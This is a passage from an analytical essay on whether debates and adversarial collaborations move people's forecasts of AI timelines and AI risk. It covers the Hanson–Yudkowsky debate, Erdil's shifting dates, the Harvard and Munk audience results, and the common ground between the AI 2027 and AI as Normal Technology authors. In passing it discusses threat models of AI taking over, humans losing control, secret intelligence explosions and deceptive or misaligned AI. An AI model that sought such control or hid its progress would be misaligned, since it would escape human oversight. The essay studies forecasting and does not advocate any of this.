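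Discussion can even make a rational person more confident. *Deliberation and confidence change* (Heinzelmann and Hartmann, 2022) models someone who puts forward a claim, expects serious objections and hears none. As long as those objections would have counted against the claim, the person should think it more likely to be true. If each side in the project had expected a devastating argument from the other and heard only familiar ones, both could reasonably have left more certain. There is no way to check this, because the organizers did not record how strong participants expected the other side's arguments to be.

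### Motivated reasoning and group loyalty

Another possible explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people judge arguments partly by whether they like the conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues leave this open. Both sides had possible motives. Some concerned participants worked on AI safety, and a very low estimate of the risk would have made their work seem less important. A superforecaster who became alarmed might have worried about looking gullible to other superforecasters. Blake accused the concerned group of spending "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity".

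Personality may matter as well, though nobody gave the participants a personality test. The skeptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and some early readers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

All six concerned participants who changed their forecasts moved toward the skeptics, and the skeptics moved in both directions. This does not fit the simplest kind of motivated reasoning, in which people accept arguments that support their own side and resist the rest. Each group deferred to its own peers, which could be loyalty or just sensible trust in people whose judgment has seemed good before.

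Another reason for caution is that people who seem unwilling to listen may just not have heard evidence that answers their own reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which people's belief in a conspiracy theory dropped a lot, and stayed lower, after a conversation with an AI that used evidence chosen for their particular belief. These beliefs changed even though psychologists have often explained them by saying that believers want them to be true. The comparison is limited, because many conspiracy theories are about past events that people can check, unlike a catastrophe in 2100.

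Rational disagreement and motivated reasoning would both have produced small changes, so we can't distinguish them by the size of the changes. A better test would be whether people update the way they said they would before they knew which side the evidence would favor. This test is possible because the project recorded how participants expected each crux to change their forecasts. If a participant said in 2023 that a result would double their estimate, but finds a reason to ignore it when it happens, that would be evidence of motivated reasoning.

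In the one early example, however, the concerned participants who became less worried because of the policy response had expected policy to matter little. They predicted their own reactions badly, but they did not ignore evidence against their side.

### Comparison with other sciences

Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely convert anyone either. Only about a third of the scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues clearly reported changed beliefs, and some rejected the question. One answered that scientists' priors "are not relevant for science!" Another scholar said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

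An arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified doing so, because they usually showed that each side was partly right and had exaggerated. So a small change of mind may be the correct response to mixed results.

Even a third is probably too high for adversarial collaborations in general. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects, including one that had broken down, but nobody from that project replied.

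These scholars also had an advantage over the participants in the AI project, because the survey included only collaborations that had produced new data. One of the projects contacted for the survey, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people's politics affect how well they revise their beliefs when they see evidence. One camp thought conservatives were more rigid, another thought people at both political extremes were, and a third thought left and right were equally rigid. The camps committed to their methods in advance and ran two studies with a total of 6,181 people.

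The AI project had no experiment like this. Its participants mostly exchanged existing arguments and reading, and most of the new evidence they got came from the news.

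## Do recorded debates move the debaters or their audiences?

Debaters rarely say that a debate changed their forecasts. Audiences do move, especially people who are new to the subject, but organizers usually measure this with a vote, which reveals little about anyone's probabilities. The clearest change of mind came from a host, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expected superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) by 2030. He had spent three months debating the question, but during those months he had also watched AI solve famous problems in mathematics.

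### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In the second half of 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, describe the main subject as "FOOM", a nickname for the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it soon leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might do this and dominate the world. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one team could find a design good enough to take it from tiny to world takeover within weeks. He took more seriously a future in which people make huge numbers of computer copies of human brains.

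The exchange had much of what critics found missing from the 2022 tournament. Two people who knew the subject well, Hanson and Yudkowsky, argued about one main question for months, in more than 50 posts that took one reader at least 20 hours to read. They also discussed the disagreement itself, in posts such as Yudkowsky's "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement". But one of Hanson's closing posts is titled "What Core Argument?"

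They debated the same themes on stage in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm, and Hanson returned to the argument in 2014. There are no before-and-after probabilities from either man, so nobody can measure how far they moved, but they seem to have ended up very far apart. A commenter in a later forum discussion, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, put Hanson's chance of "AI doom" below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. If those secondhand figures are right, the two men differ by more than 9 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 between the two groups' medians at the end of the 2023 project.

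### Two colleagues at Epoch AI

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had much more in common, as both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In early 2025 they recorded a conversation about why their timelines differed so much. It lasted about four hours, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, roughly as long as each participant in the 2023 project spent on video calls.

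Erdil and Barnett compared their median estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett's answer was 20 years or slightly more. He was only 70% to 80% sure that 30% growth would follow even if AI could cheaply match humans at everything.

The two debaters agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought AI would change the economy mainly by doing huge amounts of ordinary work, rather than by being the "country of geniuses in a data center" that some people imagine. They also thought AI was improving much faster at mathematics than at carrying out simple plans.

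Erdil argued from evolution that the simple things might take longest. Chess computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that, so such a wide gap between players suggests that evolution did little to improve people at chess. Where nearly everyone performs about equally well, as with handling objects, evolution has probably already refined the skill, and it will be harder for machines to match. Barnett agreed and suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a good test for AI.

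Erdil and Barnett accepted the same argument and still differed by a factor of about three. Barnett suggested that they had started from different priors and had been "updating in the same way" ever since. Before he knew much about AI, Erdil would have guessed that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away, while Barnett would have guessed the late 21st century. They settled on this explanation, and it is the one that best fits the 2023 project.

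Barnett also asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way", since news kept shortening his timeline and would presumably do so again. Erdil answered that he had not updated often enough to see a bias. This is a fair reply, because if each change were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. It would be weaker after several more changes in the same direction.

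Erdil had already shortened his timeline once since an earlier debate. In November 2023 he held a written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil's timeline was about three times as long as Cotra's, which was about three times as long as Kokotajlo's. Erdil said then that AI that could do any remote job was about 40 years away. By early 2025 he said it was 30 years away.

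He attributed his change of view to AI companies' revenue. In the dialogue he had predicted that the leading companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years, but by early 2025 he thought they would reach that range in 2028 or 2029. He had also been too pessimistic about mathematics, but that affected his view much less. What customers pay for AI is better evidence than a contest medal if AI matters mainly because it does ordinary work.

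The 2023 dialogue didn't persuade him, but it still helped by leaving a dated record of his predictions, so he could go back and see which ones had been wrong.

### Erdil's later dates

In April 2025 Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Erdil expected a "drop-in remote worker", able to do everything that people do remotely, around 2045. Besiroglu's dates were about five years earlier.

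Besiroglu explained why they expected such a long wait. Over about ten years, developers had increased the computing power behind the largest models tenfold nine or ten times, and a major new ability, such as game playing or fluent language, had arrived about once every three increases. He thought that only three or four more increases were possible before AI consumed a significant share of the world's output. If AI still lacked several major abilities, such as pursuing a goal over a long period, those increases would be too few to produce them all at the earlier rate.

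Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind by November 2026, when he and Kokotajlo appeared together on the podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives 2040 as Erdil's median forecast for "full automation".

| When Erdil gave the date | Event | His median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI that could do any job that can be done remotely | 40 years, or about 2063 |
| Early 2025 | The same | 30 years, or about 2055 |
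| April 2025 | A "drop-in remote worker" that can do everything people do remotely | About 2045 |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | 2040 |

The last two rows differ by five years, but they may not describe the same event. Patel doesn't define "full automation". If it includes physical work, it is harder to achieve than the remote worker of 2025, and Erdil has moved by more than five years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people use "timelines" for at least six different things, from the arrival of a particular ability to the moment when humans can no longer change what happens.

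The two rows for 2025 describe almost exactly the same event, but within a few months Erdil gave dates for it that were about ten years apart. This is not a serious fault, since he was talking aloud and said "maybe" both times. A change of five years between two podcasts is therefore too small to interpret, but the change from 2063 to about 2040 is large enough to take seriously.

Erdil's later forecasts also allow a rough check on whether he moved in response to the evidence he had treated as important. In April 2025 he said that AI was still very far from being able to play an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam. Besiroglu said that an AI finishing a game it had never seen before would be "a substantial update". By November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam within the next year, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He had already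 moved his median date earlier by about five years. It's hard to call this too small a change, because Besiroglu, not Erdil, had promised to update, and he never said by how much.

Erdil and Kokotajlo have argued about AI timelines for three years, and whether they have converged depends on whether the gap is measured in years or as a ratio. In 2023 Erdil's timeline was roughly 40 years and Kokotajlo's was four. In November 2026 Erdil's median was 14 years away, and Patel reports that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The gap shrank from about 36 years to 13, but the ratio, which was about ten to one in 2023, did not shrink. The events they were forecasting differ here too, so this comparison is rough.

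Erdil and Kokotajlo were closer on a more precise question, whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel reports probabilities of about 20% for Erdil and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil himself gave a range of 10% to 20% for the next three years. By an intelligence explosion, he meant a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips, fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He did not think the evidence for such a loop was strong enough yet.

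To reach 50%, Erdil would need evidence only four times as likely in a world heading for such an explosion as in a world that is not. The median skeptic in 2023 would have needed evidence with a ratio of more than 200 to reach the concerned group's final median.

Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much he and Kokotajlo agreed on. Both thought that even a 20% chance was serious enough to need a real plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might later need a global treaty. Some of the disagreement disappeared once they described their own views. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expected humans to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially, but did not think it likely that everyone would be dead by then.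 The two men found agreement that already existed, and Patel mentions no change in either's forecast in his summary.

They were also due to meet a month earlier. According to a sponsor's message in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, Jane Street was to revisit the 2011 debate in San Francisco in October 2026. The panelists were to be Kokotajlo, Erdil, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, with Ron Minsky of Jane Street as host. No audience vote from the event is known, and no panelist is known to have changed a forecast because of it.

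### Patel's change of mind

Patel is better evidence that arguments can change a debater's mind, because he lists his debates among the things that changed his. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. On November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected superintelligence soon after, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027.

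Patel had heard a range of views in the meantime. In September he spoke to three researchers, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Schulman expected AI to surpass top human experts at all computer-based mental work in three to four years, according to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How Far Are We from Recursive Self-Improvement?"). Patel's new date is very close to Schulman's, so he may partly have deferred to people who know more about the subject.

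Patel shifted his view despite hearing reasons for doubt from the same guests. Charlie O'Neill thought AI could automate research with a measurable target, but that nobody knew whether it could make breakthroughs when researchers can't specify the goal in advance. Beren Millidge thought AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world.

The argument that Patel says persuaded him starts from mathematics, where AI had solved many famous problems with a clear right answer by autumn 2026. Patel quotes and accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields. He thinks this matters a lot in mathematics, where people care about a proof partly because it might lead to a new theory. But an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, and doesn't mind if nobody understands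 why. If so, an AI that is good at well-defined problems and weak at theory could be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

Somebody could have made this argument in 2023, but it would have persuaded few people because AI was still bad at mathematics. Patel calls the speed of progress in mathematics "a really important update". He also heard news through his conversations. In the September interview, he and Noam Brown of OpenAI discussed how 10,000 AI agents had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. As in the 2023 project, the arguments and events came at the same time, and there was no comparison group of podcasters who followed the same events without debating anyone.

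Mowshowitz connects Patel's change to those of other people who shortened their timelines after a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. He thinks many of them were making an update they should have made earlier. Patel cites the report as evidence, but it probably wasn't the main cause of his change, because METR published it on November 5, near the end of the three months in which he says his views changed.

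Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on "significant parts" of the essay. So some of the persuasion may have happened in long private conversations with someone who already held the view. The public debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo can't have contributed, because Patel published it two weeks after the essay.

Patel and Erdil knew about the same mathematical results but reacted quite differently. Patel thinks progress in mathematics is a preview of progress in AI research. Erdil gave mathematical progress little weight in 2025, and even after the much bigger results of 2026 he doubted that automated AI research would take off. A debate could in principle settle how similar the two fields are, and this might be a more productive subject than the final date.

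### The audience at Harvard

The best measurement of an audience is Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard, because it asked for probabilities instead of a vote. Of the 89 people whose answers they matched, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The amount of movement depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change in percentage points |
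|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 6 | +6 |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before, and who raised their estimate.

The median rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose by six points. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of the chosen range as each person's estimate. The median could therefore only stay the same or move by a whole range, and a few people near the middle of the group could move it, so the average is the better summary here. In log-odds, the average rose by about 0.26, roughly as much as the superforecasters' median fell during the 2022 tournament.

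The experts did not start with higher estimates than everyone else. Before the event, familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to people's estimates, and afterwards the more familiar people gave lower ones. The simplest explanation is that the newcomers were hearing a strong case for the first time and the experts were not. This fits the 2023 project, where people who knew the arguments barely changed their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better. But only two experts changed their answers, so the difference may be due to chance.

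The survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard many new arguments might have realized how little they knew before and chosen "a little", while people who heard nothing new might have felt more expert. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are. Also, 40 of the roughly 180 attendees filled in the first survey but not the second. If doubtful people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured rise is too large.

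The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The audience had chosen to come, and Kestin was there to draw out Soares's case as well as to challenge it. An opposing speaker given the same time might well have moved the newcomers the other way.

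The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest increase among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares think this shows that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with one speaker makes a difficult question feel easier than it is.

### Votes at Jane Street and the Munk Debate

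At the 2011 Jane Street debate, the audience voted on whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control much more of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards.

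Hanson lost seven votes and Yudkowsky lost 13, so Hanson wrote that he had "won" (the quotation marks are his). One reader who checked the recording said that the 20 missing voters had become undecided. Possibly nobody changed sides. If so, the debate mainly made people less sure, which may have been reasonable after 90 minutes on such a difficult question.

Listeners gave explanations for Hanson's success that had little to do with who was right. Some thought he used simpler analogies, or benefited from summarizing Yudkowsky's arguments before answering them. Another noticed that he was much louder on the recording, probably because of where the microphone was.

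Hanson thought he could infer little about himself from the result, because "contrarians usually 'win' such debates". He had won an earlier debate against the economist Bryan Caplan in the same way, trailing 42–10 before it and 25–20 after it. One reader suggested that most people have never heard the case for an unusual view, so they have more to learn from it. If that is right, the swing depends on how unfamiliar an argument is as well as how good it is.

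At the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, a larger audience voted on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Bengio told the audience that he had once thought superhuman AI was a long way off but had changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. At least one debater had therefore changed his view substantially, but because of new AI systems rather than debate.

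Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the official result as a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a final vote of 64% to 36%. A figure of 61% support after the debate also circulated, which would make the swing six points.

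A three-point swing is small even for this series, where the median since 2008 is about six points and the largest is 28. It is also unreliable, because the voting system apparently failed at the end of the evening and the organizers asked people to vote by email. It isn't clear how many did. If 300 randomly chosen audience members had replied, and nobody in the audience had changed their mind, the result would still have differed from 67% by three points or more about a quarter of the time. The people who replied were probably not a random sample, either.

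The side that starts ahead also tends to lose votes because it has more people who might switch at random. If one in ten people on each side of the Munk audience had switched because they were tired or had never really decided, the supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving them with 63.6%. Random switching at that rate would produce almost exactly the official result, with no net persuasion by either team.

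Even a perfectly counted vote is a poor measure of the probabilities people assign, because each person decides how likely a disaster has to be before it counts as a "threat". Someone who thinks a 1% risk is high, as one of the 2023 skeptics did, could vote for the motion at 1%. If a debate moved everyone who started at 60% down to 5%, the vote might not change. But if ten people in a hundred had a threshold of 5% and went from 4.9% to 5.1%, the motion would gain ten points while the average probability rose by 0.02 points.

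The wording of the Jane Street motion had a similar problem. One reader argued that the founders of Google and Facebook already controlled more of the world than any early farmer or industrialist had. Someone who agreed could have voted with Yudkowsky without expecting an intelligence explosion.

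## What did the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology come to agree on?

The two teams agreed on eleven points, mostly about AI that can't yet match top humans and about policies that both thought would be useful in any future. They had held most of these views before they started writing together. The clearest change in forecast came from the *AI 2027* team, which had pushed its dates back by two to four years. The team attributed this to events and to improvements in its model, and did not mention the debates.

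### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo summarized it two months after its release on the Limitless podcast, in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). In his account, AI first automates coding, which speeds up AI research until AI can do all of the research too. Research then speeds up again and produces superintelligence, all within 2027. Most people notice little that year because the changes happen inside AI companies, but the economy is transformed in 2028.

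Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor set out a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that a new AI method changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. With earlier technologies this took decades. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if AI research speeds up enormously.

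AI as Normal Technology gives no probabilities. It argues that a meaningful probability requires either a set of similar past events or a precise model, and that neither exists for AI risk.

### A year of argument

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already met in November 2024 on an Undark podcast episode, *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, whose hosts wanted to find common ground. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Narayanan gave at most 1% even by 2029 or 2030, and found one in a million more believable.

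Narayanan and Kokotajlo found that their forecasts diverged over whether an AI that could automate AI research could then learn other professions. Narayanan thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that AI would automate AI research within five or ten years, because he considered it one of the easier kinds of work to automate, but he doubted that such an AI could go on to acquire the skills of thousands of other professions. Kokotajlo thought that automated researchers would invent ways for AI to learn a job as fast as a person does, which Narayanan called possible but unlikely. Neither changed his numerical forecast, though both said they had agreed more than they expected.

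On the recording, one of Narayanan's arguments tentatively changed what Kokotajlo would accept as safe. Kokotajlo had said that alignment would matter more once AGI existed. Narayanan answered that if people are ever relying on alignment to keep them safe, "then we've already lost". Kokotajlo liked this answer and wondered aloud whether two years at OpenAI had left him with standards that were too low.

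Narayanan and Kokotajlo argued mainly about superintelligence in the Limitless debate in June 2025, after both works had come out. Narayanan said that AI beats people at chess because chess rewards raw computation, but that most tasks are more like writing, where performance is limited by knowledge of the world and by how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo replied that, by his definition, a superintelligence only has to be slightly better than the best humans at every important mental task. Narayanan then asked why AI that was only slightly better would transform the economy.

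Kokotajlo based his answer on speed. His team had imagined AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as humans. A company staffed by them would be like one that works 30 times as fast but has a thirtieth of the computing power for its experiments. The team asked researchers at AI companies how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down, combined the result with a second method, and estimated that AI research would go about 25 times as fast. For the rest of the economy, Kokotajlo started from how quickly American factories switched from making cars to making planes in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligence could do something similar in a third or a fifth of the time. He called the research estimate a hasty, back-of-the-envelope calculation, but its steps are clear enough for a skeptic to dispute a specific one.

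That summer the team replied to the essay in writing, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six claims:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly.
- There are strict speed limits on AI progress.
- Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.
- People can control AI without aligning it.
- Policymakers can give less weight to "speculative" risks.
- Nobody needs to prepare yet for distant ones.

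Narayanan and Kapoor had cited self-driving cars, which took over two decades of cautious road testing, as an example of the limits on how quickly AI can progress. The reply was that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data AI needed, and future AI may need less.

The two sides also disagreed about how fast AI was already spreading. To show that it was spreading fast, the AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discussed a different survey, in which most doctors said they used AI. They noted that this included transcribing dictated notes, and that only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They added that each side seems to become more certain of its own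 interpretation as more evidence comes out.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Many readers had looked for a position between the two works. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a mixture is likely to be inconsistent, because each work presents a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology affects society. They concluded that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

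They also thought Alexander's reply mostly didn't address their argument. For him, the main question was whether AI would start to improve itself (*recursive self-improvement*). They had hardly discussed this, because they thought the real obstacles were outside the AI and couldn't be removed by a better design. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. So recursive self-improvement matters more to their thesis than the rest of their answer suggests.

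Their best example of talking past each other concerns forecasting. "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of humans at forecasting events such as elections. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit would be exactly the human level, since humans did not evolve for forecasting contests and the best human methods have kept improving since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor said this missed the point, because they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability and so expect the human level to keep rising too. They read the AI Futures Project's reply several times and still could not tell where they agreed with it.

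This defense makes the prediction harder to test, because any AI that forecasts well can also help the human team. According to Alexander, AI forecasters have now at least caught up with top humans on ordinary questions. That makes the prediction look weaker than it did in 2025, but Alexander is a party to the dispute, and a tie would not show that AI "meaningfully" outperforms humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write a point-by-point rebuttal. They had held eight to ten moderated conversations in a year and preferred that format because people can ask naive questions and clear up confusion immediately. Damien Laird had made much the same complaint about the comment threads in the 2022 tournament.

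### The eleven points

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, grew out of a two-day workshop at CSET that July. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent the workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a draft from his conversations with both sides, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Kapoor and Narayanan edited it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

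Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI". The article uses it for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Point of agreement | Kind | Did both sides hold it before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Definition | Kokotajlo did, but his team's summer reply points the other way |
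| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Definition | Yes |
| 3. AI will probably max out most existing benchmarks soon | Forecast | Probably |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Forecast | No, Kokotajlo's earlier date conflicts with it |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Forecast | Yes |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, and it should not be the only defense | Present fact and policy | Mostly |
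| 7. Current AI should not control critical systems | Policy | Probably |
| 8. Developers should face transparency rules and outside audits | Policy | Yes |
| 9. Governments need more technical expertise | Policy | Probably |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | Yes, for AI short of AGI |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one | Policy | The skeptics had barely discussed it |

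### Which points were new?

Three of the points show some sign that somebody moved. The strongest is the forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team wrote that it agreed "only barely", and gave these medians:

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in the joint article |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

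Kokotajlo could not have signed this point in April, because his median of 2028 meant at least an even chance of strong AGI before 2029. According to a footnote, the dates moved later because of events and improvements to the team's timelines model, which outside critics had examined closely by then. The agreement may have been temporary, since Patel reported a year later that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the point he had signed.

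It is less clear that the two sides came to agree that AI is normal before strong AGI. Kokotajlo had already said on Undark that people could treat AI as a tool until AGI arrives, and at the Limitless debate he said that AI was changing the world slowly for now, as he had predicted. But the reply that his team published in the summer called AI "a profoundly abnormal technology" because of how doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using it. A few months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote that AI would continue to spread fairly gradually. They may have reconsidered, or the team may never have been united, since Narayanan and Kapoor treat the reply as Alexander's, and he did not sign the joint article.

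The skeptics' most noticeable change concerns a secret intelligence explosion. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". In November, they joined a warning that rapid, secret progress could be catastrophic, and asked governments to look out for it. Their emphasis changed more than their forecast, because they still expected a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow any such process. They had also supported early warning systems and transparency rules from the start.

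The joint article says that nobody should rely on alignment as the last or only line of defense, which seems to repeat a remark Narayanan made in 2024. It also uses somewhat stronger language than the skeptics' earlier essay. AI as Normal Technology had called deceptive AI "a mere engineering problem", while the joint article says people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

Two of the other points required little concession from either side. Narayanan could easily agree that strong AGI would not be normal, since he had said in 2024 that the implications of AGI would be "hard to overstate" and gave it at most a 1% chance of arriving by 2030. The statement also covers only strong AGI that people have "developed and deployed" within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect deployment to be slow, so this condition already assumes that they were wrong about its speed. The comparison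 with the internet sets only a minimum, and the two sides had always disagreed about how far AI would go beyond it.

Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore human experts on every ability benchmark that the leading companies were then reporting, including SWE-Bench for software and Humanity's Last Exam for academic knowledge. But Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests are weak evidence of whether AI can do a job, while the *AI 2027* team treats some of them as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. Each side could therefore see the forecast come true and take it as support for its own view.

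### What stayed in dispute

Most of the remaining disagreements are about what happens as AI approaches strong AGI:

| Question | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI handle simple tasks reliably? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
| Will humans still be better at many jobs? | Perhaps not for long | Yes, for at least 50 years |
| Can a company build strong AGI in the lab? | Yes, once AI automates AI research | No, it needs slow feedback from the real world |
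| Can outside controls keep advanced AI safe? | Only while AI is fairly weak | They will help to manage its effects |

As in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration, the two sides agreed about the next few years but not about what comes later, so early evidence may not settle the dispute. A reader of the joint article asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The article does not answer that question, though a full adversarial collaboration would have. Its authors wrote that they were still working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures.

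### The skeptics' position in 2026

By November 2026 the two sides' timelines had moved further apart, because the AI Futures Project had sharply shortened its forecasts and the skeptics had not. On November 10, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organizations change.

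Some of the apparent concessions were already in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which described electricity and the internet as transformative and accepted that AI abilities would probably increase indefinitely.

The treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more. "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, discussed it in a few sentences, allowing that it might be possible but predicting a gradual increase in automation instead. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to it. The first question on STABL's 2026 research agenda is how to measure progress towards it. Kapoor and colleagues do not present this as a change of view. They link their claim about bottlenecks to the 2025 essay, and say they take self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. They want to test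 those forecasts, and in their first trials expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably claim that their views have been consistent, since Narayanan gave automated AI research a real chance as early as 2024. But devoting a research program to this possibility suggests that they consider it more important than they did in 2025, when they explained why they hardly discussed it.

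Each side could cite evidence available in late 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. This acceleration is well short of the 25-fold speedup in *AI 2027*, though the scenario reaches that figure only when AI matches the best human researchers.

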